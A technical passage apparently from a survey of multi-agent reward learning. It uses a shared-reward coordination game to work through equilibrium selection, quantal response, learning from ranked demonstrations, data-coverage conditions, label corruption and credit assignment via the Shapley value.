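The stag hunt gives each player its own payoffs. One might hope that the difficulty goes away when all agents share one reward, as they do in MA-TREX. A small game shows that it does not. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive the same number:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First agent: B** | 0 | 6 |

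Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, since the reward is 0 if one agent alone deviates from either. Suppose the demonstrators have settled on (B, B), perhaps because each learned early that the other usually picks B.

A learner that treats the demonstrators as jointly optimal wrongly concludes that (B, B) is worth at least as much as (A, A). A team trained on the resulting reward has no reason to leave (B, B) and collect the other 4 points. A learner that assumes only that the demonstrators are at an equilibrium avoids this error, but it learns nothing about (A, A), which could be worth 10, 0 or −50. Even knowing every equilibrium of the game would show only that (A, A) beats the mismatches, not that it beats (B, B). The Nash imitation gap doesn't distinguish the two outcomes either, because it is zero at both.

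One ranked pair corrects the order, because if a judge ranks a recording of (A, A) above one of (B, B), the learned reward has to score (A, A) higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, the judge will rank them this way 98.2% of the time. Someone else has to produce the recording of (A, A), because these demonstrators would never play it.

Combined with the equilibrium assumption, that one pair is enough to identify (A, A) as the best joint action, because (A, A) beats (B, B) and (B, B) does at least as well as either mismatch. T-REX and MA-TREX do not assume equilibrium. From this pair alone, they could score (A, B) at 50, so they also need recordings of mismatches that the judge has ranked low. But they can use demonstrators who are not at any equilibrium, and Huang and colleagues remark that methods built on Nash solutions require more of their demonstrators.

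A single ranked pair shows which outcome is better but not by how much, and agents that are unsure what their partners will do need to know the size of the difference. Choosing A gives the higher expected reward if the partner chooses A more than 37.5% of the time, since 10 × 0.375 equals 6 × 0.625. If the learned reward for (A, A) is 7 instead of 10, that threshold rises to about 46%. Repeated judgements of the same pair can be used to estimate the difference, because under the Bradley–Terry model they disagree less often when the difference is larger.

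Abboud and Gal (2026) prove in *ARMS* that two reward functions have the same Nash equilibria if, for every agent and every fixed choice of the other agents' policies, both put the trajectories that agent can produce in the same order. The proof assumes that the environment and the other agents' choices are deterministic. This assumption matters because the game above has a third equilibrium, in which each agent picks A with probability 0.375, and changing the 10 to a 7 moves that equilibrium without changing the order of the outcomes. The theorem also requires a complete ordering, which a small set of ranked recordings cannot supply.

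As in Garrido-Merchán's game, agents with the exact reward can still miss the best outcome. If they begin as copies of the demonstrators, each expects 0 from A and 6 from B, so both stay with B. A ranking can correct the team's objective, but the two agents still have to switch together to reach the best outcome.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so their behaviour will rarely be an exact equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) fits utilities by minimising the total amount that players could gain by deviating alone from their recorded actions. In a simulated market where firms compete through the quantities they produce, the method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an established alternative gave degenerate estimates. The method doesn't resolve doubts about which equilibrium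 the players have reached. For recordings of (B, B), the loss is zero under both the true reward and a reward that values (A, A) at 0.

A more common approach builds the mistakes into the model. In a quantal response equilibrium, each agent chooses action a with probability

μ(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ),

where Q(a) is the expected return of a, averaged over what the other agents may do, and the sum runs over all the agent's actions. The temperature τ controls the noise. Near zero, agents almost always make their best choice, and at high temperatures they choose almost at random. The same equilibrium results from adding a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to each agent's return, which is why papers also speak of entropy-regularised games. The advantage for a learner is that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, so the frequency of each action carries information about the size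 of the rewards.

Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the stag hunt. They suppose that one player chooses Stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, which fits temperatures of 2 and 1 respectively. If the learner knows the temperatures and that the game is symmetric, the two frequencies give two equations. Solving them shows that Stag beats Hare by about 3 when the other player hunts stag, and that Hare beats Stag by about 1 when the other player hunts hare. Both values are correct, and they rule out both false reconstructions.

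Freihaut and Ramponi rely on regularisation to make the equilibrium unique, for which they cite earlier work. In their example it is unique, because the noise is large compared with the payoffs. Weaker noise gives no such assurance. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, an agent whose partner picks A with probability p expects 16p − 6 more from A than from B. At an equilibrium with the same temperature for both agents, p has to satisfy

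p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(16p − 6)/τ)).

| Temperature | Probability of A at each equilibrium | Expected team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003, 0.331 or nearly 1 | 6.0, 3.8 or 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.957 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 4.4 |

Below a temperature of about 2.1 the game has three equilibria, and above it only one. If demonstrators almost always choose B and the learner assumes a temperature of 1, the true reward fits their behaviour, but that behaviour contains almost no information about the reward for (A, A). With mismatches worth 0, rewards of 10 for (A, A) and 6 for (B, B) explain the frequencies, but so do rewards of 0 and 5.97. If the learner instead assumes a temperature of 3, the true reward predicts that the agents choose A about 96% of the time, so the learner has to reject the true reward to explain the demonstrations. Regularisation strong enough to leave only one equilibrium also prevents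 the learner from explaining the behaviour as that of a team stuck at the worse equilibrium.

Even if the equilibrium were unique, the reward would not be identifiable. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an agent's behaviour reveals the reward of each of its actions only as an average over what its partner does, which leaves more unknowns than equations. They recover the reward up to a constant when the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and the reward is a sum of one term for each player's action. The second condition alone excludes the game above, because it requires (A, A) and (B, B) together to be worth as much as the two mismatches together, and here the totals are 16 and 0.

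Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also study two-player zero-sum games in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. They assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. When the players have m and n actions, a quantal response equilibrium gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. The weights are identifiable if and only if d of these equations are independent. If each player has ten actions, at most 18 weights can be identified, although the payoff table has 100 entries.

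That result requires the learner to know the temperature. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies the case where the temperature is unknown. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so careful players with little at stake look the same as careless players with a lot at stake. If the learner assumes an overall size for the weights, it can recover both the weights and the temperature, unless the players choose uniformly at random. In simulations, the relative weights were still accurate when the assumed size was up to ten times too large or too small. These guarantees are for zero-sum games, so they don't carry over to teams, whose agents share a reward.

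### MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL and MAMQL

The best-known algorithms choose between equilibria in different ways. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* begins by choosing the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. It has to assume that this equilibrium is unique, because the set of equilibria may not be convex. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, the rule selects the equilibrium in which each agent picks A with probability 0.375. This earns 3.75 on average, less than either of the other two equilibria.

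The practical algorithm, MA-GAIL, is only loosely based on this theory. It trains one classifier per agent to distinguish that agent's behaviour from its demonstrator's, and trains the policies until the classifiers cannot tell the difference. Given recordings of (B, B), it learns to play (B, B). Yu and colleagues point out that if training succeeds completely, every classifier outputs a probability of 0.5 everywhere, so no reward can be recovered from the classifiers. This is one reason MA-GAIL seldom did much better than its demonstrators in the MA-TREX experiments.

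MA-AIRL does try to recover rewards. Yu and colleagues base it on a process in which agents take turns choosing actions. An agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the agent's reward for that action given the others' current actions and λ is an inverse temperature. Every action always has a nonzero probability, so the process converges to the same distribution over joint actions from any starting point. They call this distribution a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. Unlike the quantal response equilibrium, it is unique at every temperature, because agents respond to one another's actual choices rather than to averages.

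When all agents share a reward, the long-run probability of a joint action is proportional to exp(λr). In the example with λ = 1, (A, A) has a probability of 98.2% and (B, B) has 1.8%. The model thus treats the team as a single chooser that sometimes errs, and it is a poor fit for a team that has settled on (B, B). From (B, B), an agent switches to A on only about one turn in 400, so a short recording might show only (B, B). A learner that fitted the long-run distribution to such recordings would rank (B, B) above (A, A).

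Yu and colleagues replace this fit with an easier one, maximum pseudolikelihood, which fits each agent's recorded action given the others' actions. If the recordings show (B, B), the method compares that outcome only with the two mismatches, so it leaves the reward for (A, A) undetermined, as the Nash condition does. They report that the learned rewards correlate highly with the true ones, but they tested the favourable case of expert demonstrators, who are more likely to have found a good equilibrium.

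*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MAMQL. For each agent, it learns a critic that estimates the value of that agent's own actions, averaged over what the others are likely to do. The quantal response formula then gives the agent's policy from the critic. A further network learns a reward for each agent that agrees with the critic on average. Haynam and colleagues report that MAMQL often beat earlier multi-agent methods by factors of two to five in average reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery. But many rewards have the same averages, so MAMQL needs a regularisation term to choose among them.

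One of their tests, a grid world called Gems, resembles the game with payoffs of 10 and 6. Each of two agents can collect gems of its own colour for 1 point each. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same moment, so an agent that goes to one alone gets nothing for it. When Haynam and colleagues trained the expert demonstrators, they added reward for approaching purple gems. They could do this because they knew where the better equilibrium was, but a user who needs to infer the reward may not know that.

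A learned reward can also reproduce agents' behaviour while misrepresenting their motives. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that maximum-entropy and inverse Q-learning methods fail to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. An agent that helps a teammate may value the teammate's success or may only benefit from it. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a representative reward from recorded social behaviour instead of trying to find the true one. This reward is chosen to make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects of the others.

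Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop the assumption that a team has reached an equilibrium. They study people who work together for the first time and adapt as they discover one another's goals. Their method starts from a set of typical goals and estimates, step by step, which of these each member would have attributed to the others. It then infers each member's reward separately. In a simulated two-player rescue mission, the method came close to the true rewards when the set included goals similar to the teammates' real ones. When the set included opposite goals, the inference failed to converge. A designer who uses this method therefore needs a good guess at what the team members might want.

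### When agents may leave the plan

So far the aim has been to recover a reward. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, ask instead whether self-interested agents would keep following a learned joint policy. Their example is a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers. If no driver can gain by ignoring their private recommendation while the others follow theirs, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are independent of one another.

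Tang and colleagues compare two targets for a learner that imitates an existing app, the expert. The value gap is the most that any driver loses under the new app if everyone obeys it. The regret gap compares how much a driver could gain by disobeying the new app with how much a driver could gain by disobeying the old one. They prove that closing the value gap may not reduce the regret gap. In their counterexample, the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, yet its regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the episode. This happens because one agent's deviation leads to a state that the expert never visits. The expert would have responded well there, but its demonstrations don't show the learner how.

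Two algorithms control the regret gap. BLADES can ask the expert what it would recommend in new states. MALICE works from recordings alone but assumes they cover the states well enough. Under the same assumption, thinner coverage weakens the guarantee for ordinary imitation but not the one for MALICE.

Low regret shows that a plan is stable, which matters if agents may disobey, but it doesn't show that the plan is good. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, no agent has a reason to deviate if (B, B) is recommended. A team of robots under common control will follow (A, A) if told to, so it needs a comparison of the two plans. Learning a stable plan does depend on having data about deviations, which also matter for reward learning. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that, without further access to the expert, the difficulty of learning a Nash equilibrium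 unavoidably depends on how well the recordings cover what happens when one agent deviates. This requirement is closely related to unilateral coverage.

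## Which joint behaviour the ranked data must cover

In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, one comparison ranks (A, A) above (B, B) but does not constrain the scores of the mismatches, so a network could still score (A, B) at 50. More recordings of good teamwork would not fix this if the agents always coordinate, because the mismatches would never appear. The data must also include cases where one agent departs from the coordinated choice.

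How much other joint behaviour the ranked data must cover is a question about offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. MA-TREX is only partly offline because it trains its policies in a simulator. The simulator shows where a joint action leads, but not how the judge would rank the result.

### Three kinds of coverage

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures coverage with U_D(π), the uncertainty that a dataset D leaves about a joint policy π. It is large when π leads to joint behaviour that D rarely contains. The table below lists three conditions from weakest to strongest, where π* is a Nash equilibrium. The last column applies them to the one-shot game with five agents and ten actions each, for an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

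| Coverage | What must be small | Joint actions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | U_D(π*) | 1 |
| Unilateral | U_D(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ | 46 |
| Uniform | U_D(π) for every joint policy π | 100,000 |

A sixth agent with ten actions would add nine joint actions to the unilateral requirement but multiply the uniform requirement by ten. In a task with many steps, a deviation is a whole policy, so the data must also cover the states the team reaches when an agent deviates and what happens there.

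Rankings make coverage harder to achieve than it looks. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) separate what the data show about the environment from what they show about the reward. Any single recording shows how the environment responds to the agents, but only the difference between the two recordings in a pair carries information about the reward.

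Suppose the return of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features, φ(τ), with unknown weights. A comparison of τ with τ′ then bears only on x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′). Linear models of this kind collect the differences in a matrix

Σ = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty about a difference x is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). If n pairs all show the same difference, the uncertainty about it is roughly 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000. For a difference at right angles to everything in the data, it is the length of x divided by √λ, however many pairs there are.

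The learner therefore learns nothing about the reward from a thousand recordings of (A, A) compared with one another, because every difference is zero. Recordings of the mismatches do not help either if the judge compares them only with each other. Some chain of comparisons has to connect them to (A, A).

Real experts' returns vary a little, but comparisons between them are still weak evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better of two trajectories only 55% of the time when their returns differ by 0.2, compared with 88% when they differ by 2.

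### Two games that the same data fit

The first theorem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states that single-policy coverage is not enough to find an equilibrium. The result has a precedent in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022), where the learner sees the rewards themselves. Cui and Du construct two games that differ in a single entry. Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ to maximise the resulting entry, and player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂ to minimise it.

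| Joint action | First game | Second game | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁, b₁) | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| (a₁, b₂) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (a₂, b₂) | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| (a₂, b₁) | 0 | 1 | No |

In the first game, the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). Player 1 would get 0 by switching, and player 2 would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching. In the second game, player 1 would switch away from (a₁, b₁) to get 1, and the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). The data contain both equilibria, so they satisfy single-policy coverage whichever game is the true one.

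No ranking of these recordings can distinguish the two games, because in both, player 1 prefers (a₂, b₂) to (a₁, b₂) and (a₁, b₂) to (a₁, b₁), and player 2 has the opposite order. Knowing the exact numbers would not help either. Cui and Du prove that whatever joint policy a learner returns, and however much data it has, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

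The missing joint action can be reached from either equilibrium by changing one agent's action. The data contain every other such deviation, so the example also shows that no general guarantee can allow even one gap in unilateral coverage.

### Why unilateral coverage suffices

The second theorem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is positive: with unilateral coverage, a learner can find an approximate equilibrium from preferences alone. The learner has to be cautious, however. Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Offline congestion games*, describe a method of the required kind, which runs as follows:

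1. Estimate each agent's reward for every joint action, with an error bar that is wide where data are scarce.
2. For each joint policy, take the most that an agent could get by choosing freely while the others stay put, using the top of the error bars.
3. Subtract what the agent gets from the joint policy itself, using the bottom of the error bars.
4. Return the joint policy for which the largest such difference, over all agents, is smallest.

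Take the game with payoffs of 10 and 6 again. Suppose the data cover (A, A) and both mismatches to within 1 point but never show (B, B), so its payoff could be anything from −50 to 50. At (A, A), an agent could get at most 11 and gets at least 9, a difference of 2. At (A, B), the first agent could get as much as 50 by switching to B, while the pair might get as little as −1 by staying, a difference of 51. At (B, B), the difference is 100. The learner picks (A, A), which has the smallest difference, and no agent can gain more than 2 by leaving it.

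The uncertainty about (B, B) doesn't matter because reaching it from (A, A) takes two deviations. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that the gap of the returned policy is at most twice the sum of two error bars, one for the equilibrium and one for the worst-covered deviation from it, so uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect the bound.

The amount of data needed depends on the rarest deviation. For two-player zero-sum games, Cui and Du show that the gap is at most on the order of √(C\*SABH³/n), where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions, H is the number of steps and n is the number of recordings. C\* is the largest ratio between how often a deviation leads to a situation and how often the data contain it. If some deviation always leads to a situation that makes up 1% of the data, C\* is at least 100. Halving that share to 0.5% doubles the number of recordings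 needed for the same guarantee.

MA-TREX trains the team on the network's best guess, without such caution, so if the guess for (B, B) happens to be 50, the team will choose (B, B). The theorem therefore gives MA-TREX no guarantee, even with unilateral coverage. The iterative version of MA-TREX partly fixes this, because a team that exploits an overrated outcome produces recordings of it, which the judge can then rank low.

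### Covering deviations from an unknown equilibrium

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that checking for unilateral coverage is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data suffice to find it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) makes the same objection and defines coverage around a known reference policy instead.

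Someone collecting recordings would naturally take a similar approach, starting with the best team available and replacing one member at a time. The recordings then cover deviations from that team, and the theorem applies if the team is at an equilibrium.

The requirement may also be stricter than most tasks need. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) notes that unilateral coverage is necessary only in the worst case. Its bound requires good coverage of just one deviation per agent, the one that looks best under the most optimistic estimate. For example, if an agent could drive into a wall, a few recordings of the crash are enough to rule that out, without a precise estimate of how bad it is.

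### One label per agent, or one for the team

The theory in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* assumes more feedback than MA-TREX gets. Every pair of joint trajectories comes with one label per agent, generated from that agent's own reward. With three agents, each pair has three labels, and the learner fits three rewards.

If the agents share one reward, a single label can replace the three without losing anything essential, since all three would be noisy labels of the same reward. But the guarantee is then weaker than a team would want. Recordings of (B, B) and the two mismatches give unilateral coverage of (B, B), so a cautious learner can return (B, B) with a gap close to zero while the team earns 6 instead of the 10 available at the better equilibrium. The data have to include that better equilibrium as well as the deviations from the one the team already plays.

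A team under common control could also do without part of the requirement. It is in effect a single agent that chooses joint actions, and Cui and Du note that a cautious single-agent learner needs data only on the optimal policy. Ranked data must still include some other behaviour to compare with that policy. Data on deviations matter to such a team mainly because practical algorithms are less cautious than the ones in the proofs.

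The trouble is more serious when agents have different rewards and the judge ranks only their total. Jiang and colleagues study games in which players choose which facilities to use, such as roads, and each facility pays every user an amount that depends on how many use it. One of their examples has two players, who may each use either facility, both or neither:

| Reward per user | First game | Second game |
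|---|---|---|
| Facility 1, one user | 1 | 1 |
| Facility 1, two users | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Facility 2, one user | −1 | 1 |
| Facility 2, two users | −1 | −1 |

At equilibrium, both players use facility 1 in the first game, but each uses a different facility in the second. The data contain three situations: both players use facility 2, for a total of −2; one uses facility 1 and the other uses nothing, for a total of 1; or one uses both facilities while the other uses facility 1. The last total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 in the first game and 2 × (−0.5) + 1 in the second, both of which equal 0. A judge who compares totals therefore ranks the three situations identically in both games.

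Separate labels for each player would distinguish the games. The player who shares facility 1 in the last situation gets 0.5 in the first game and −0.5 in the second, so that player prefers sharing it to using nothing only in the first. Jiang and colleagues prove that coverage that is sufficient when each player's reward is visible can fail when only the total reward is visible, no matter how much data there is.

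More varied recordings can make up for the lost detail. Jiang and colleagues show that totals are enough if, for each facility, the data include the equilibrium number of users, one more, one fewer and none, while the use of the other facilities stays the same. Subtracting the total for the empty facility from the other totals gives that facility's contribution. A judge who only ranks recordings would have to compare the same ones many times before a learner could estimate these differences.

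### Spread, Reference, Tag and Overcooked

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests the theory on four tasks. Spread and Reference are the landmark and reference tasks from the MA-TREX experiments. In Tag, pursuers chase a faster prey. In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen and must prepare and serve soup. The study compares recordings of expert teams alone with mixtures that also include recordings of weaker teams and of teams in which one agent departs from the expert policy.

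According to the paper, the experiments confirm that unilateral data matter. The experiments are less direct evidence than the theorems, because adding weaker agents both covers deviations and gives the judge pairs that are easier to tell apart. The easier comparisons alone could improve the reward learned from a mixture.

In Overcooked, if every recorded team that cooks a soup also serves it, the rankings cannot show whether cooking or serving earns the reward. A reward network that credits only the cooking fits the labels perfectly, but a team trained on it may keep cooking soups without serving them. One low-ranked recording of the missing deviation, in which an agent cooks a soup and its partner fails to serve it, would expose the mistake.

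Even with good coverage, the learned reward can be concentrated in a few timesteps, because the comparisons constrain only its sum over a trajectory. The reward network can put the whole sum on the easiest cue, such as an opening message that only expert teams send.

The study penalises sudden jumps by adding a weight α times the mean squared change in reward from one step to the next. For the team that covered 1, 2 and then 3 landmarks, the true scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean squared change of 1, while scores of 0, 0 and 6 have one of 18. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 have a mean squared change of 0, so the penalty is lower for an even spread than for the true scores. The pairwise loss has to counteract this through comparisons of other recordings.

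Smoothing helped on Spread and Reference but not on Tag or Overcooked. This may be because the true reward on Spread and Reference depends on distances, which change gradually, while in Tag and Overcooked it comes in bursts, when a pursuer touches the prey or a cook serves a soup. Smoothing only narrows down the rewards that fit the data, so it cannot make up for joint behaviour missing from the data.

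The study's other technique puts the caution in the proofs into practice by penalising the reward for behaviour that is unlikely under the dataset. It estimates how likely the behaviour is by imitating the recordings. If the network wrongly scores (A, B) at 50 and nobody ever played it, a large enough penalty cancels the error.

A strong penalty keeps a team close to its demonstrators, which is a drawback because T-REX's best results come from going beyond them. It also makes the returns harder to interpret, because with expert-only data a heavily penalised policy is close to a copy of the experts and could score well even if the learned reward were worthless.

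### When some of the labels are wrong

All these results assume that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, whose errors are random. Nika and colleagues study deliberate tampering. In their contamination model, an attacker inspects the whole dataset and alters a share ε of it at will, with ε below one half, and can change both recordings and labels. With 10,000 pairs and ε = 1%, the attacker can alter any 100 pairs.

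This is harsher than the test in which T-REX tolerated having about 15% of its comparisons wrong, because an attacker can target behaviour that few comparisons cover. If only 100 of the 10,000 pairs show a certain deviation, the attacker can reverse all of them, and the learned reward will favour the deviation. Thin coverage and corruption therefore make each other worse. One of the theorems requires the coverage of the least-covered direction to be at least five times ε.

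With n agents and m pairs, the bounds on the equilibrium gap have the following form, leaving out factors for the length of the episode, the number of features and the quality of coverage:

| Coverage | Bound on the gap | Part due to corruption, per agent, at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nε^(1−o(1)) + n/√m | About 0.01 |
| Unilateral | n√ε + n/√m | 0.1 |

The exponent 1 − o(1) makes the corruption term under uniform coverage almost linear in the fraction of corrupt data. Reducing that fraction from 1% to 0.01% would shrink the term about a hundredfold under uniform coverage but only tenfold under unilateral coverage. Adding more pairs reduces the second term but not the first.

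The difference comes from how precisely the learner can estimate the reward. Under uniform coverage, a robust version of maximum likelihood brings every reward weight close to its true value. Under unilateral coverage, some weights remain uncertain, and the learner can only narrow the reward to a set of candidates that explain the labels about equally well. It searches this set for the reward that would make the equilibrium gap largest, then chooses a joint policy that does well under that reward. Nika and colleagues leave open whether another method could improve on √ε.

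The bounds show how the error scales, but they can't be used to estimate how many labels a real project needs. The full bound for uniform coverage contains a factor of exp(H), where H is the number of steps, and this factor is about 72 billion for a 25-step episode like those in the particle tasks. Nika and colleagues report no experiments.

Both methods also take too long to run, because they evaluate every joint policy. With only two states, five agents with ten actions each already have ten billion deterministic joint policies. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices, for instance through a shared coin flip, and no agent can gain by opting out before it learns what it is supposed to do.

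In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, the agents could flip a coin between (A, A) and (B, B), for an average of 8. If one agent ignored the coin, it would average 5 by always choosing A or 3 by always choosing B, so neither agent gains by ignoring it. No pair of independent policies can produce this behaviour, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

Agents can help find such an equilibrium without searching through joint policies. In each state, all agents repeatedly shift probability towards the actions that have done well against the others, and the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. After T rounds, this adds a term of order n²/T to the gap, and the dependence on corruption stays at √ε. The running time is quasi-polynomial, slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential.

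With the weaker target, a team that shares one reward can end up earning less than it could. The team's best joint policy is already a Nash equilibrium, but the coin flip between (A, A) and (B, B) passes the new test while earning 2 points less than (A, A).

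## What a ranking of teams reveals about their members

With good enough coverage, a learner can recover the team's return about as well as comparisons allow, but it may still learn little about the individual agents. Comparing more recordings can supply some of the missing information, but no number of joint rankings can supply all of it.

### What comparisons fix about the team's return

Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated comparisons reveal how far apart two returns are, because the judge errs less often on wide gaps. If the judge never erred, every repetition would give the same answer and the learner would find out only which return is higher. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, such noisy comparisons narrow down the reward further than perfect ones do.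 They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a judge who answers at random one time in ten errs as often on wide gaps as on narrow ones, so those errors don't reveal the size of the gap.

A ranking alone can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose a team can follow a safe plan that returns 1, or take a gamble that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise returns 0. If success returns 3, the gamble returns 1.2 on average and the team should take it. If success returns 2, the gamble returns only 0.8 on average, so the safe plan is better. A perfect ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks, even error-free preferences never contain enough information to find the optimal policies.

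Even when the learner knows the exact differences in return between episodes, it can move reward between time steps without contradicting them. Skalse and colleagues show that this doesn't affect which policies are best when the comparisons are of whole episodes. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments would remove this freedom, but the snippet comparisons in T-REX don't, because each snippet gets the label of the whole trajectory it came from.

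### Shares that cancel out

Suppose the team reward is a sum of individual rewards, r = r₁ + … + rₙ, each of which may depend on the global state and the joint action. Adding an amount cᵢ to each agent's reward, with c₁ + … + cₙ = 0 in every situation, doesn't change the team reward, so every team return and the predicted probability of every comparison also stay the same. No joint ranking, whether noisy or perfect, can therefore distinguish the original individual rewards from the altered ones. The amounts can differ from one situation to the next, so a learner can freely choose n − 1 of them in each situation.

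The game with payoffs of 10 and 6 shows how much this can matter. Here are two ways to divide its reward between the agents:

| Joint action | Team reward | Equal shares | Skewed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 10 | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| (B, A) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (B, B) | 6 | 3, 3 | −3, 9 |

If every agent maximises the team's total reward, it does not matter how that total is divided among them. MA-TREX trains its agents this way, so ambiguity about the shares does not affect it. Skalse and colleagues state the general principle that ambiguity in a reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

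If each agent maximises its own share, the way the reward is divided can lead to a bad outcome for the team. Under the skewed shares, the first agent gets more from A whatever its partner does, since 9 is more than 0 and −2 is more than −3. The second agent likewise gets more from B, since 2 is more than 1 and 9 is more than 0. The only equilibrium is therefore (A, B), which gives the team a reward of zero, even though the shares fit every comparison perfectly. The shares also matter to anyone deciding which agent to retrain or replace.

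*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) explains that individual rewards can always be added to produce a team reward, but they can't be recovered from the total. Sometimes the environment provides the breakdown, as in a foraging benchmark the paper uses, where the reward goes to the agents that helped collect the food. A joint ranking doesn't show which agents earned the reward.

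### When contributions add up

The skewed shares are possible because each agent's share can depend on what its partner does. Suppose instead that it may depend only on the agent's own behaviour, so that

r = r₁(x₁) + … + rₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is what agent i does. If the recordings include cases where one agent changes its behaviour and the others keep theirs, the change in team return belongs entirely to that agent. Comparisons then fix each agent's share up to a constant, which has no effect on what the agent prefers to do.

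For example, suppose two agents sort crates, and the team's return is the number of crates sorted in a shift. When working, the first agent sorts three per shift and the second sorts one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both numbers can be learned by repeatedly comparing shifts in which only one agent works with shifts in which both are idle. But if the agents always work together or idle together, the comparisons determine only the total of 4, which could be split into shares of 3 and 1, 0 and 4, or even 14 and −10.

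In practice, agents may only occasionally vary separately. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs both agents work in one recording and idle in the other, while in 100 pairs one agent works in the first recording and the other in the second. By the linear measure of uncertainty from the discussion of coverage, the difference between the agents' contributions is then ten times as uncertain as their total. The MA-TREX demonstrations may have this problem, since they came from three stages of joint training in which all the agents presumably improved together. Comparing an early recording with a late one gives little evidence about which agent's improvement mattered.

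The assumption of additive contributions can also be false. Suppose two agents have to lift a heavy table, and the team's return is 4 if both lift and 0 otherwise. Each agent adds 4 if its partner lifts and nothing if its partner doesn't. An additive model fitted to the four outcomes by least squares gives each agent 2 for lifting. It predicts that one agent lifting alone is better than both standing idle, although the return is 0 in either case. More data would not help, because the returns are already known exactly. Dividing the 4 between the agents requires a rule for sharing credit for what they can only achieve together.

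### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. It starts from a function v that gives the value of every possible team S, with v = 0 for the empty team. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that agent i should receive

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all teams S that do not contain i. The formula has a simple interpretation. The agents join the team one at a time in random order, and each agent receives the average of what it adds on arrival. In the case of the table, whoever arrives second adds 4, so each agent receives 2.

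*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates Shapley's result that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. The shares add up to the value of the whole team (efficiency). Agents that contribute equally to every team receive equal shares (symmetry), and an agent that never adds anything receives nothing (null player). If two games are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two games (linearity).

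The Shapley value needs numbers, and a ranking of teams may not provide them. The two games below rank the seven possible teams of three agents in the same order. They differ only in the values of agents 1 and 3 together and of agent 1 alone:

| Team | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 alone | 4 | 2 |
| 2 alone | 1 | 1 |
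| 3 alone | 0 | 0 |

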